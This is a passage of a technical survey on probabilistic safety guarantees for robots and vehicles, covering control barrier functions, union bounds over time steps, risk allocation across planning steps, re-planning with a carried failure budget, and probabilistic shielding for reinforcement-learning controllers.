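A δ that holds at every safe state is enough for the product bound, but a neural network gives no such assurance by itself. Mestres and colleagues obtain one by correcting the controller's output. Their 2025 method uses a barrier function B that is at least zero inside the safe set and negative outside it. For every safe state x there must be a control input u for which

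P(B(f(x, u, d)) ≥ α·B(x)) ≥ 1 − δ

This is the barrier condition for worst-case safety with "for every d in D" replaced by a probability. The designer chooses α between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the next state only has to be safe, while at α = 0.9 B may fall by at most 10% in one step. At each step, a safety filter takes the controller's proposed input and applies the nearest one that satisfies the condition.

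The product bound is proved one step at a time. If the vehicle is safe at step t − 1, then B(x_{t−1}) and α·B(x_{t−1}) are both at least zero. With probability at least 1 − δ, B(x_t) is at least α·B(x_{t−1}), so x_t is also in the safe set. Because this holds after any safe history, the per-step probabilities multiply, and the vehicle stays safe for all T steps with probability at least (1 − δ)^T.

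That last step requires each d to be drawn independently from the same distribution. A gust that lasts ten steps violates this assumption unless the state x includes the current wind. Brakes that are weaker than modeled also violate it, because δ may then be wrong at all 36,000 steps.

*Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions* (2025) and *Quantifying Trade-Offs Between Stability and Goal-Obfuscation* (2026) later adopted the rule for choosing δ.

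An exact check of the condition requires the full distribution of d, which engineers rarely have. Mestres and colleagues give four sufficient conditions that require less information. In the table, M is B(f(x, u, d)) − α·B(x), the amount by which a step satisfies the barrier condition, and it must be at least zero with probability 1 − δ. The last column shows what each condition would require of the delivery vehicle, with δ = 2.8 × 10⁻⁸.

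| What the engineers know | Sufficient condition | Demand on the delivery vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| The mean of M and an upper limit b on it | Mean of M ≥ b(1 − δ), from Markov's inequality | The mean must be within one part in 36 million of its upper limit |
| The mean and variance of M | Mean of M ≥ √((1 − δ)/δ) standard deviations, from Cantelli's inequality | The mean must be 6,000 standard deviations above zero |
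| Samples of d, with limits on M | Sample average of M ≥ b(1 − δ) plus an allowance for sampling error, from Hoeffding's inequality | The number of samples grows with 1/δ² |
| Samples of d from any distribution | M ≥ 0 for every sample, with about (2/δ)(ln(1/β) + 1) samples | About 1.2 billion samples |

The fourth row assumes one steering input and a disturbance in one direction. It also assumes that M is convex, which makes the best input easy to find. Collecting 1.2 billion samples at ten measurements a second would take nearly four years of continuous driving.

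If M were known to follow a normal distribution, a mean of 5.4 standard deviations would be enough, compared with 6,000 when only the mean and variance are known. The gap is much smaller for a single step with a risk of 0.001, where the figures are 3.1 and 32. Not knowing how likely rare disturbances are therefore raises the required mean far more on long missions, because each step's share of the risk is so small that the required mean depends almost entirely on the far tail of the distribution.

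The confidence parameter β must also be divided over the T steps. The input the filter selects depends on both the state and the data, so an unrepresentative sample could lead to a bad input at some steps and not at others. If each step's condition holds with confidence 1 − β/T, the union bound gives confidence of at least 1 − β that they all hold. Splitting β increases the required sample size much less than splitting ε. For an overall β of 0.01, going from one step to 36,000 raises ln(T/β) from 4.6 to 15.1, while 1/δ rises 36,000-fold.

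#### The quadruped tests

The simulated four-legged robot mentioned earlier had to walk along a corridor one metre wide under random sideways pushes. Mestres and colleagues tested all four conditions on it, with 400 runs for each. The failure rate was well below the 88% that the product bound allows over 20 steps.

They attribute the difference partly to limited knowledge of the disturbances and partly to approximations that make the conditions easier to solve. Another reason is that the bound treats each step separately. It allows a failure probability of 0.1 wherever the robot is, even in the middle of the corridor, where a single push is very unlikely to carry it to the wall.

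Conditions that led to fewer failures generally also stopped having a solution at lower noise levels. As the standard deviation of the pushes rose, the Markov condition became unsatisfiable first, at 0.03, followed by the Hoeffding condition at 0.13, the Cantelli condition at 0.16, and the condition that checks every sample at 0.21. Beyond these levels, some states have no input that satisfies the condition, so the proof no longer applies. These limits occurred with a permitted risk per step 3.6 million times the delivery vehicle's share.

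The team then tested a real robot. They recorded disturbances over 5,000 steps, used the Hoeffding condition, and sent the robot at one metre per second along a three-metre course with a sideways slope and slippery plates. It stayed within bounds in four of five runs, whereas the unfiltered controller and a filter that ignored disturbances both failed consistently. The comparison is good evidence that accounting for disturbances helped. However, five runs barely test the probability, since four successes in five are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 28% to 99.5%.

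### Objections to per-step guarantees

Some methods give a probability for each step but not for the whole run. *Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Safety Barrier Certificates* (2020), for example, keeps the chance of avoiding a collision above a set level at each time step. In the reviews published by NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, one reviewer objected that the paper had no notion of a collision probability for a full trajectory, and that this probability would tend to 1 as the robots met more and more often. Another asked over what horizon the robots were supposed to be safe. NeurIPS recommended accepting the paper, but the summary review asked for clarification of the long-term risk.

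The objection is right about what such a guarantee proves. If each encounter is 99% safe after any safe history, the product bound guarantees only about a 5% chance of getting through 300 encounters. But this doesn't mean that the robots will eventually collide. In the ice example, the true failure probability would still be 5% if the icy stretch were longer. Collisions would become certain in the long run if the risk of each new encounter, among robots that have been safe so far, stayed above some fixed positive level.

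When the length of the run is known, the remedy is to choose a smaller δ. Lew and colleagues point to the harder case of a robot whose task length is not known in advance, so there is no T to divide by. Shares that shrink quickly, such as ε/2, ε/4 and ε/8, have a finite total even over an endless run, but they soon become too small to use. Lew and colleagues instead looked for a source of risk that does not need a new share of ε at every step.

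### One bound on a fixed unknown

A fixed unknown is such a source. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, consider a machine whose next state is

x_{t+1} = h(x_t, u_t) + g(x_t, u_t)

Here h is a known physical model and g is its error, a fixed but unknown function. The machine has no random disturbances. The controller uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method, to learn g from noisy measurements. For each combination z of state and input, the method gives an estimate μ(z) of g(z) and a standard deviation σ(z), which is small near past measurements and large far from them.

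A theorem from statistical learning then provides a band around the estimate. With probability at least 1 − ε,

|g(z) − μ(z)| ≤ κ·σ(z) for every z, at all times

κ = G + 4λ·√(γ + 1 + ln(1/ε))

G is an upper limit on the complexity of g, λ measures the noise in the data, and γ measures how much the data could reveal about g. The number of time steps does not appear in the formula, although γ grows as data accumulate. Lowering ε from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ raises ln(1/ε) only from 6.9 to 13.8.

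The safety proof uses the band once and contains no probability after that:

1. Assume that g lies inside the band. The controller can then compute a region that must contain the next state, from that a region for the state after it, and so on for several steps.
2. The controller accepts a plan only if all these regions lie inside the safe set and the last one lies inside a smaller set where a backup controller is known to work.
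3. It carries out the first step of the plan and tries to make a new one. If it finds none, it continues with the old plan and finally switches to the backup.

By induction, the machine always has a safe way to continue while g is inside the band. It can fail only if g is outside the band, which has probability at most ε. The total failure probability is therefore at most ε, however many steps the machine runs. This is the extreme case of clustering, and applying the union bound would needlessly multiply this limit by T.

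The method's assumptions are demanding. Engineers must know a valid G, although g itself is unknown, and must supply the backup controller and the set where it works. The planner also needs the machine's exact state. The first version of the method, in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (2018), was stricter because the backup had to keep the machine inside that set. The later version lets the machine leave the set as long as it stays safe.

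The theoretical κ can also be too cautious to use. Koller and colleagues set it to 2 in their experiments, so the theorem does not supply an ε for those runs. Lew and colleagues report that researchers usually choose such factors by rule of thumb when they use Gaussian processes. Although risk no longer accumulates over the mission, uncertainty still accumulates within each plan, and the computed regions grew quickly even with κ = 2. A simulated pendulum explored best when the controller planned four steps ahead. At five steps, uncertainty about the final state made the controller too cautious.

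*Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) uses a similar argument for a filter that works with any learning algorithm. The filter lets a proposed input through if it can find a backup plan that leads to a known safe region, and otherwise changes the input as little as possible. The system is also deterministic with fixed unknown parameters, and one probability covers all time steps. Lew and colleagues allow new disturbances at each step but assume they are bounded. They use a single confidence set for the unknown parameters and plan for the worst disturbance within the bounds.

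The delivery vehicle may have both a fixed unknown and unbounded noise, in which case only part of its risk can be paid for once. Suppose that engineers fit the band before the first mission, that it is correct with probability 1 − β, and that for every g inside it the noise causes a failure at step t with probability at most δ_t. Then

P(any failure) ≤ β + δ_1 + … + δ_T

If each source gets half of the 0.001, β is 0.0005 and the noise is left with about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ per step. A wrong band would affect every vehicle that uses the same model, as misjudged brakes would.

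## Splitting a failure budget across time steps

The union bound limits only the sum of the shares δ_1 to δ_T, so the shares don't have to be equal. The delivery vehicle can use more of its 0.001 at a narrow gate and less on an open road. Engineers call this choice risk allocation. The allocation affects the route because each share determines how far the planned path must stay from an obstacle at that step.

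### From a share to a safety margin

Suppose the planned path passes a wall at distance c_t at step t. Disturbances push the vehicle off the path, and its sideways error has mean zero and standard deviation σ_t. The vehicle hits the wall if its error in that direction exceeds c_t. If the error follows a bell curve, the probability of a hit is at most δ_t when

c_t ≥ σ_t · z(δ_t)

Here z(δ) is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed error exceeds with probability δ. The right-hand side is the safety margin, which converts the probability requirement into a distance that a standard path planner can handle.

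*Moment State Dynamical Systems for Nonlinear Chance-Constrained Motion Planning* (2020) shows how to bound the probability of being inside an obstacle with several sides. A vehicle inside a polygon is on the inner side of every edge, so the probability of being inside is at most the probability of being on the inner side of any one edge. The planner can use whichever edge gives the lowest bound. Each obstacle gets its own share of the failure budget at each time step, and by the union bound, the total failure probability is at most the sum of these shares.

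Engineers who know only the mean and variance of the error can use Cantelli's inequality. For any error X with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and any positive m,

P(X ≥ m) ≤ σ² / (σ² + m²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives a margin of σ·√((1 − δ)/δ). The table repeats the earlier figures for a share of 10⁻³ and for the delivery vehicle's equal share, and adds the case where errors in every direction matter.

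| What engineers know about the error | Margin for δ = 10⁻³ | Margin for δ = 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, one direction matters | 3.1σ | 5.4σ |
| Bell curve, every direction in a plane matters | 3.7σ | 5.9σ |
| Mean and variance only, one direction matters | 32σ | 6,000σ |

The middle row uses the formula σ·√(2 ln(1/δ)). *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (Pilipovsky and Tsiotras, 2020) uses the same formula to keep a spacecraft inside a cone.

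If σ is one centimetre, Cantelli's margin for the smaller share is 60 metres. At least one error distribution requires a margin this large. An error that is 60 metres once in 36 million steps, and almost exactly zero otherwise, also has a standard deviation of one centimetre. Small shares therefore need only modest margins when engineers can justify a bell curve far out in the tails, but impractically large ones when they can't.

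In *Free Final Time Adaptive Mesh Covariance Steering via Sequential Convex Programming* (2026), the size of the noise depends on the state, so positions generally aren't Gaussian even if the starting position is. The paper uses margins based on the mean and variance. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* warns that Cantelli's inequality makes the controller much too cautious when the noise is Gaussian. Margins can also come from recorded errors. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (Calafiore, 2026) combines these margins with the same union bound.

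### Equal and unequal shares

For example, a ten-step run might have a failure budget of 1% and an obstacle close to the path only at step 6. Splitting the budget equally gives each step 0.1%, so the vehicle must stay 3.09σ from the obstacle.

The other nine steps hardly use their shares. If the planner cuts each share to one in a million, those steps need a margin of 4.75σ, which an open road easily provides. The planner can then allot 0.999% to step 6, which reduces the margin needed there by a quarter, to 2.33σ. If σ is ten centimetres, the vehicle can pass 23 centimetres from the obstacle instead of 31.

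Unequal shares reduce the margin at step 6 by more when engineers have to use Cantelli's inequality. Equal shares then require a margin of 32σ at that step. Giving each of the other steps 0.01% leaves 0.91% for step 6 and cuts its margin to 10.4σ, about a third as large. But each of the other steps then needs 100σ of clear space, or ten metres.

Suppose that only 100 of the 36,000 steps in the delivery vehicle's hour are close to an obstacle. If those steps receive nearly the whole budget, each gets about 10⁻⁵ and needs a margin of 4.3σ instead of 5.4σ. This split requires identifying those steps in advance, which is difficult for a vehicle that re-plans as it drives.

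Splitting the failure budget equally across time steps is still common. *Free Final Time Adaptive Mesh Covariance Steering via Sequential Convex Programming* does this and calls it the standard approximation, but notes that planners can also optimise the shares.

An operator may also want separate budgets for different kinds of failure. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) describes a small passenger aircraft that should fly over a scenic area on its way to Bedford, Massachusetts. In one version of the task, the passengers accept a 1% chance of missing the scenic area or the destination, but only a 0.0001% chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone. With a single budget, the planner could use the risk allowed for missing the scenic area to fly closer to the storm.

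### Iterative Risk Allocation

The right shares depend on where the path is tight, but the path depends on the margins and so on the shares. Ono and Williams (2008), in *Iterative Risk Allocation*, deal with this by alternating between the two. They call a constraint active if the planned path lies exactly at its margin, so that a smaller margin might allow a cheaper path. Their algorithm has six steps:

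1. Give every constraint the same share. With N constraints at each of T time steps, this is ε/(TN).
2. Compute the margins and find the cheapest path that respects them.
3. Count the active constraints, and stop if all of them are active or none are.
4. For each inactive constraint, compute the probability p of violating it on the current path. Lower its share from δ to ρδ + (1 − ρ)p, where ρ is a number between 0 and 1.
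5. Add up all the shares, subtract the total from ε, and divide what is left equally among the active constraints.
6. Return to step 2, unless the cost has stopped changing.

The 2008 listing of the method reverses the inequality in its stopping test. Pilipovsky and Tsiotras print the inequality correctly.

The table applies the algorithm to the ten-step example, with ρ = 0.7 and a negligible risk at the nine steps without an obstacle.

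| Round | Share of each other step | Share of step 6 | Margin at step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1% | 0.1% | 3.09σ |
| 1 | 0.07% | 0.37% | 2.68σ |
| 2 | 0.049% | 0.56% | 2.54σ |
| 3 | 0.034% | 0.69% | 2.46σ |
| 10 | 0.003% | 0.97% | 2.34σ |

The objective value can never rise from one round to the next, and more than half of the possible reduction comes in the first round. Each inactive constraint keeps a share of the failure budget larger than its actual risk, so the current path remains valid. Shrinking the margins on the active constraints then adds new paths without removing the current one.

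### Why the problem is convex, and what can still go wrong

Ono and Williams prove that choosing the shares is a convex problem if the system is linear, the noise is Gaussian, the cost is convex and the budget is at most one half. In a convex problem, the average of two valid solutions is also valid, and its cost is at most the average of their costs. A split that no small change can improve is therefore the best split overall.

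The proof averages two solutions. In a linear system, averaging their control inputs also averages the planned paths. The averaged path stays far enough from the walls because the bell-curve margin for the average of two shares is no larger than the average of their margins. For example, shares of 0.1% and 0.9% require margins of 3.09σ and 2.37σ, which average 2.73σ, but their average share of 0.5% requires only 2.58σ. This property holds only for shares up to one half, which is why the budget has a limit, though any sensible safety budget is far below it.

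The argument fails when an obstacle is in the middle of the road, because the average of a path to the left and a path to the right goes through the obstacle. Ono and colleagues therefore search over which side of each obstacle to pass, and solve a convex problem for each choice of sides they test. They use branch and bound, which discards whole groups of choices that cannot beat the best path found so far.

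A neural network isn't linear either. If a network steers the vehicle along the planned path, the size of its errors may depend on the path, and the errors may not follow a bell curve. The proof of convexity then no longer applies, and margins that assume a bell curve may be too small.

Even for a convex problem, Iterative Risk Allocation may miss the best split, because it stops when every constraint is active. Suppose a path goes through two narrow gaps and the failure budget is 1%. Each σ of margin uses ten units of fuel at the first gap and one at the second. Equal shares of 0.5% require 2.58σ at both gaps, which uses 28.3 units. Both constraints are active, so the algorithm stops at once. Giving the first gap 0.93% and the second 0.07% would change the margins to 2.35σ and 3.19σ and reduce fuel use to 26.7 units.

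The algorithm also needs a valid path in its first round. In the ten-step example, if a street had room for a margin of 2.33σ but not 3.09σ, the algorithm would have no path to start from, even though a valid split exists.

The standard alternative is the subgradient method, which estimates how the cost changes with each share and adjusts the shares accordingly. It converges to the optimum if its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, but it is slow. Ono and Williams's version may also fail to find a valid path when one exists.

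### The test on 237 random problems

Ono and Williams compared the methods on 237 simulated problems. In each one, an object moving along a line had to stay between two randomly generated limits for ten steps, with as little control effort as possible and a failure budget of 5%. They then estimated the actual failure rate from 10,000 simulated runs.

Two older methods served as comparisons. Ellipsoidal relaxation draws an ellipsoid around the likely outcomes of the whole run and keeps all of it inside the limits. Particle control samples random disturbances and plans directly on the resulting runs.

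| Method | Average cost | Average computing time | Actual failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative Risk Allocation | 0.0906 | 0.33 s | 3.8% |
| Subgradient method, shrinking steps | 0.0978 | 26.4 s | 1.8% |
| Ellipsoidal relaxation | 0.3502 | 0.05 s | below 0.001% |
| Particle control | 0.0959 | 212.2 s | 2.8% |

Ellipsoidal relaxation was the fastest method but used almost none of the permitted risk, and its plans had an objective value nearly four times as high. Particle control came close to the lowest objective value but took about 640 times as long as Iterative Risk Allocation. It also doesn't guarantee that a plan stays within the failure budget when the sample is finite, whereas the other methods do under the Gaussian model.

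Iterative Risk Allocation matched or beat 300 rounds of the subgradient method on most problems and was never worse by more than 0.01. A second version of the subgradient method, with constant steps, had an average cost of 0.0957. Its reported failure rate of 30.6% is probably a misprint for 3.06%, since shares that add up to 5% cannot produce a rate that high.

These results are good evidence that the algorithm is better than the older methods, but they don't show how much unequal shares help, because the comparison didn't include equal shares.

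### Choosing the feedback as well

Reducing σ_t also shrinks the margin σ_t·z(δ_t). Stronger feedback does this by correcting errors sooner, but takes more control effort. Covariance steering plans the path and the feedback together, so that the machine's possible positions end up with a chosen average and a limited spread. The margin is now a product of two unknowns, so optimising both at once is no longer a convex problem. Pilipovsky and Tsiotras alternate as before, holding the shares fixed while they optimise the path and the feedback, then updating the shares by Iterative Risk Allocation.

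A simulation compared equal and optimised shares for a 300-kilogram spacecraft that had to dock with another in 15 four-second steps without leaving a line-of-sight region. The failure budget was 3%. The actual risk was 1.23% with equal shares and 2.998% with optimised shares. Two existing predictive controllers with equal shares had risks of 1.13% and 0.11%.

The figure of 2.998% is surprisingly close to the budget. Pilipovsky and Tsiotras define it as the probability of any failure during the run, which could be this close to the sum of the shares only if almost no run violated two constraints. But a spacecraft that is outside the region at one step is likely to still be outside at the next. The figure may be the sum of the separate risks, in which case the true failure probability is lower.

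Coming closer to the budget was also a doubtful improvement here. The algorithm reduced its objective only slightly, while the reported risk more than doubled. The final spread of positions also grew, though it stayed within its limit. An operator who cares about safety might well prefer equal shares. Using more of the risk budget is worthwhile only if it makes the route much shorter or makes a route possible where there was none.

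*Chance-Constrained Gaussian Mixture Steering to a Terminal Gaussian Distribution* (2024) modifies the algorithm for a starting position described by several overlapping bell curves. *Stochastic Data-Driven Predictive Control with Equivalence to Stochastic MPC* (2023) applies it to a controller built from recorded data. Each time step has its own failure budget, which the algorithm divides among that step's constraints.

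*Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* argues that alternating between optimising the shares and optimising the feedback may not converge even to a local optimum, because each stage holds the other's choice fixed. Its method prepares 125 feedback rules in advance, then chooses one rule and the shares together in a single optimisation at each planning step. To let a solver handle this efficiently, it replaces the function z with curves that are slightly larger, so the margins remain safe.

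The method also penalizes risk by adding the shares of the failure budget, times a multiplier, to the objective it minimizes. With the multiplier ten times larger, a simulated vehicle took a longer path and stayed further from an obstacle. Such a penalty stops the planner from taking more risk for a negligible improvement in the rest of the objective.

The tests measured computing time with a failure budget of 15% over a ten-step plan. The table compares the fastest version of the method with solving a separate problem for each of the 125 rules.

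| Case | Combined method, mean time per plan | Every rule separately, mean time per plan |
|---|---|---|
| No obstacle | 0.31 s | 1.40 s |
| One obstacle | 0.35 s | 224 s |

With an obstacle, the combined method was about 650 times as fast, but it would still be too slow for the delivery vehicle, which has a tenth of a second for each decision. The tests didn't compare the cost of the resulting paths with the cost under equal shares, so they too don't show how much the choice of shares reduces the cost.

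The vehicle's shares could also be too small for the replacement curves, which are accurate for ordinary shares. At a share of 2.8 × 10⁻⁸, the curve based on logarithms gives a margin of about 6.4σ, while the exact value is 5.4σ.

### What the best split leaves unused

Even with optimised shares, the union bound can count the same failed run several times. Li, Kolmanovsky and Girard (2019) measured this remaining overcounting in *An analytical safe approximation to joint chance-constrained programming with additive Gaussian noises*. They simulated two masses joined by a spring and a damper, whose positions had to stay below a limit for 20 steps. The controller planned all its inputs in advance and made no corrections, so an early disturbance could affect many later steps.

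They also tried a bound that avoids the union bound over time steps. They rewrote the noise as independent components and gave each one a permitted range. If every component stays within its range, the whole run is safe. Because the components are independent, the probability that they all stay in range is the product of their individual probabilities.

| Failure budget | Actual failure rate, union bound with optimised shares | Actual failure rate, independent components | Reduction in cost |
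|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.2% | 8.9% | 12% |
| 40% | 4.2% | 22.6% | 18% |

Even with optimised shares, the controller used only about a tenth of the permitted risk. With the new bound, it used more of that risk and achieved a better objective value, but the resulting problem is generally not convex, so a solver may return a suboptimal plan. In a second example, based on an F-16 aircraft, the average computing time rose from 1.8 to 4.9 seconds.

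Failure budgets of 20% and 40% are far above what an operator would accept for a vehicle. If the union bound overstated the delivery vehicle's much smaller risk tenfold, correcting it would reduce the margin only from 5.4σ to 5.0σ, assuming a normal distribution. With Cantelli's inequality, the same correction would reduce the margin from 6,000σ to about 1,900σ.

### Tighter versions of the union bound

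Overcounting can also be reduced by looking at pairs of steps. Let F_t again be the event that the vehicle is outside the safe set at step t. Then

P(any failure) ≤ [P(F_1) + … + P(F_T)] − [P(F_1 and F_2) + … + P(F_{T−1} and F_T)]

For the vehicle that slides off the road for 100 steps, the second bracket subtracts 99 neighbouring pairs from the 100 steps, which leaves one. In general, the difference counts separate excursions from the safe set, and every failed run has at least one. In the earlier ice example, this bound gives the true value of 5% instead of 50%.

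The formula is a special case of Hunter's bound, which can subtract the overlap of other pairs when it is larger, as long as the chosen pairs form no closed loop. In *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation*, Patil and Tanaka (2021) compared several bounds on 100 simulated robot paths. They treated the average of 100,000 simulations per path as the true collision probability.

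| Method | Mean error, percentage points | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Union bound | 40.6 | 0.01 s |
| Neighbouring pairs | 10.3 | 0.18 s |
| Hunter's bound | 8.6 | 2.41 s |
| Simulation | (reference) | 46.8 s |

Subtracting neighbouring pairs removes three-quarters of the error and takes little extra computation. The resulting bound is also a sum over time steps, like the union bound, so Patil and Tanaka suggest building it into path planners. However, they tested it only on finished paths, from a planner that avoided obstacles without adding any margin for noise. The improvement could be quite different for paths that already meet a failure budget of 0.001.

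Shorter time steps also loosen the bound based on neighbouring pairs, but much more slowly than they loosen the union bound. *Upper Bounds for Continuous-Time End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation* (2022) also covers collisions between steps. It models the robot's error as Brownian motion, a continuous random walk. By the reflection principle, the probability that such a walk reaches a given level by some time is twice the probability that it is beyond that level at that time. The paper combines this principle with the union bound and Hunter's bound to get a guarantee for the continuous path from checks at separate steps.

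Schmid and colleagues avoid shares altogether. They enlarge the system's state and use dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step, to enforce the limit on the whole run directly. For a continuous state, they have to divide the space into a grid, and they bound the resulting error in the safety probability. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* points out that the best controller under a joint constraint may have to take past states into account, or even choose some of its actions at random.

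## Keeping to the budget while re-planning

The ways of splitting a budget described so far apply when the vehicle follows a single plan to the end. A model predictive controller carries out only the first step of each plan before making a new one, so keeping each plan within a failure budget does not guarantee that the whole mission stays within it.

### Why safe plans can add up to an unsafe mission

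Suppose each plan covers ten steps and has a failure budget of 1%, split equally. The vehicle takes one step from each plan, with a 0.1% risk of failure. Over 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds, the union bound reaches 100%. If the risk is 0.1% at every step after any safe history, the vehicle has a 63% chance of failing within those 100 seconds, although each plan was 99% safe when the controller made it.

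The mission can still exceed its budget if each plan's share is scaled to the plan's length. For the delivery vehicle, a ten-step plan gets 0.001 × 10/36,000, or about 2.8 × 10⁻⁷. But a planner that can split this amount unequally may assign all of it to the first step, then do the same when it re-plans after that step. Over 36,000 steps, the total is then 0.01, ten times ε. In general, the total can reach ε multiplied by the number of steps in a plan.

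*Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (2021) gives the example of a car that has to get through two curves with a failure budget of 10%. The best initial plan is to take the first curve fast, which uses the full 10%, and the second slowly. If the car survives the first curve, the controller re-plans with a fresh 10% and takes the second fast too. The overall probability of a crash is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%.

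One remedy is to limit the risk of each plan's first step to ε/T. This is sound, but it gives up the advantage of unequal shares, and a strong gust may leave the vehicle in a state where no input meets the limit. The alternative is to carry the remaining budget from step to step as part of the state. Let ε_t be the budget remaining at step t, with ε_0 = ε. If the next step fails with probability p, the remaining budget after surviving it is

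ε_{t+1} = (ε_t − p) / (1 − p)

The formula follows from setting p + (1 − p)·ε_{t+1} equal to ε_t. In the two-curve example, p is 0.1 at the first curve, so no budget remains and the car has to take the second curve slowly.

Here p must be the risk of the next step alone. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, warn that subtracting the risk of the whole remaining plan counts future risk twice. Suppose the delivery vehicle has 0.001 of its risk budget left, and its plan has a risk of 0.0001 at the next step and 0.0005 later. Subtracting all 0.0006 leaves 0.0004, which is less than the 0.0005 still to come, so the controller would have to reject the rest of its plan after that step even if nothing had gone wrong. Subtracting only 0.0001 leaves about 0.0009, which is enough to cover the 0.0005.

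### Probabilistic shielding

A vehicle may need a larger budget after some outcomes than after others. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, let the controller choose a separate remaining budget for each possible next state. Their method applies to systems with finitely many states and a known probability P(x′ | x, u) of moving from state x to state x′ under input u.

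Before training starts, software computes m(x), the lowest failure probability that any controller could achieve from state x. It is 1 in an unsafe state, and elsewhere

m(x) = the minimum over u of Σ P(x′ | x, u)·m(x′)

where the sum runs over all possible next states. The usual way to solve this equation is to start with zero in every safe state and apply the formula repeatedly. The values rise towards the true ones, so stopping early understates the danger. The team therefore used a version that also computes an upper bound, and built the shield from that bound.

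The shield then pairs each state with a number that the paper calls the safety level, although a higher level permits more risk. It is the remaining budget ε_t. At each step, the controller proposes an input u and a level ε′(x′) for every possible next state. The shield permits only proposals that satisfy two conditions:

- Σ P(x′ | x, u)·ε′(x′) ≤ ε_t
- ε′(x′) ≥ m(x′) for every possible next state x′

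The first condition limits the average of the next levels, weighted by how likely each state is. An unsafe next state always has level 1, so this average includes the immediate risk. Giving all the safe next states the same level produces the formula for ε_{t+1} above. The second condition stops the controller from relying on a level of safety that no controller could achieve. It also means that the controller is always permitted to choose the safest input and set the next levels equal to m. A controller may also choose at random between inputs, and the first condition then applies to the average over its choices.

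#### A road that may be wet

Suppose the delivery vehicle has its full budget of 0.1% left and is about to turn into a road that has a 90% chance of being dry and a 10% chance of being wet. The turn itself has no risk. The table shows two permitted ways to set the next levels.

| Road | Probability | Lowest achievable failure probability, m | Levels that favour the dry road | Levels that favour the wet road |
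|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 90% | 0.01% | 0.067% | 0.01% |
| Wet | 10% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.91% |
| Weighted average | | 0.049% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

With the levels in the fourth column, a vehicle may take a shortcut with a 0.06% risk if it finds the road dry, but has to drive as safely as possible if it finds the road wet. The overall risk is 0.9 × 0.06% + 0.1 × 0.4%, or 0.094%.

A controller that reset its budget to 0.1% after the turn would get both cases wrong. On the wet road it would find no acceptable plan, because even the safest one has a 0.4% risk. On the dry road it could take a shortcut with a 0.1% risk, which would bring the total to 0.13%. The vehicle on the dry road cannot take this extra risk because the missions that met a wet road have already used it. However, any risk the vehicle avoided by driving carefully is available later.

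#### Why every permitted controller is safe

Let F_n be the probability of failing within n steps from a given state and level. The proof that F_n never exceeds the level is by induction on n.

F_0 is 0 in a safe state and 1 in an unsafe one, where the level is also 1, so the claim holds for n = 0. Suppose it holds for n steps. The probability of failing within n + 1 steps is the weighted average of F_n over the possible next states. By assumption, this average is at most the weighted average of those states' levels, which the first condition limits to the current level. The claim therefore holds for every n. Since the starting level is ε, the probability of failing within n steps of the start is at most ε.

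The argument holds however the controller chooses among the permitted options, so it covers an untrained neural network as well as a trained one. It also doesn't use the union bound, so a single long excursion from the safe set counts only once.

The shield also allows any controller that meets the budget, provided the controller sets the level for each next state to its own failure probability from that state. With exact values of m, the best shielded controller is therefore as good as the best controller that meets the budget.

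#### Tests and the need for a model

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues trained shielded controllers on six simulated tasks with between 81 and about 100,000 states. The controllers stayed within their failure budgets throughout training and testing. In four grid-world tasks, they also earned the highest possible reward or close to it. Training was slightly slower than without a shield, and much slower in two tasks where the direct route led through lava and the controller had to find another. Two standard methods for training under safety constraints seemed to learn the constraints, but neither found good behaviour in all the tasks.

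One task had the same failure budget as the delivery vehicle, 0.001, but lasted 40 steps, and failure meant sending too many data packets at high speed. The largest task was a version of Pacman. The team could leave the coins out of the safety calculation because they don't affect whether the ghost catches the player. The trillion-cell grid mentioned earlier, for a system with six state variables, would have ten million times as many states as the Pacman task.

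The shield also needs correct probabilities for every event that affects safety. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. If the road in the example were wet 20% of the time instead of 10%, the same choices would give a failure probability of 0.128%, and the shield would not detect the error.

### What is lost without a known model

Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, replace m with a critic, a neural network that learns from experience to estimate the lowest achievable cost. The shield again carries a remaining budget, but the guarantee is weaker:

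expected discounted cost ≤ budget + 2Δ / (1 − γ)

Δ is the critic's largest error over all states and inputs. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, and a cost t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one.

With γ = 0.99, for instance, a failure 100 seconds ahead would count 0.00004 times as much as an immediate one, so the bound would hardly limit failures late in the delivery vehicle's hour. The critic's error would also be multiplied by 200. To keep any overrun of the 0.001 budget within 10%, the critic would have to be accurate to within 5 × 10⁻⁷ everywhere, and engineers can't measure its largest error without knowing the true values. The proof that the shield preserves the best controller also covers only systems without randomness.

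Even so, the method had the best balance of safety and reward of any tested on six simulated robot tasks, and on two of them it stayed below the cost limit throughout training. But those limits were average costs of 5 or 10 per run, a very different requirement from one failure in 1,000 runs.

Goodall and Belardinelli's RECREG has a simpler rule. It trains one controller for the task and a backup purely for safety. At each step, it checks whether the probability of failure would be below a threshold δ_t if the vehicle applied the task controller's input once and used the backup from then on. If so, the vehicle applies the input. Otherwise the backup acts. The thresholds add up to at most ε.

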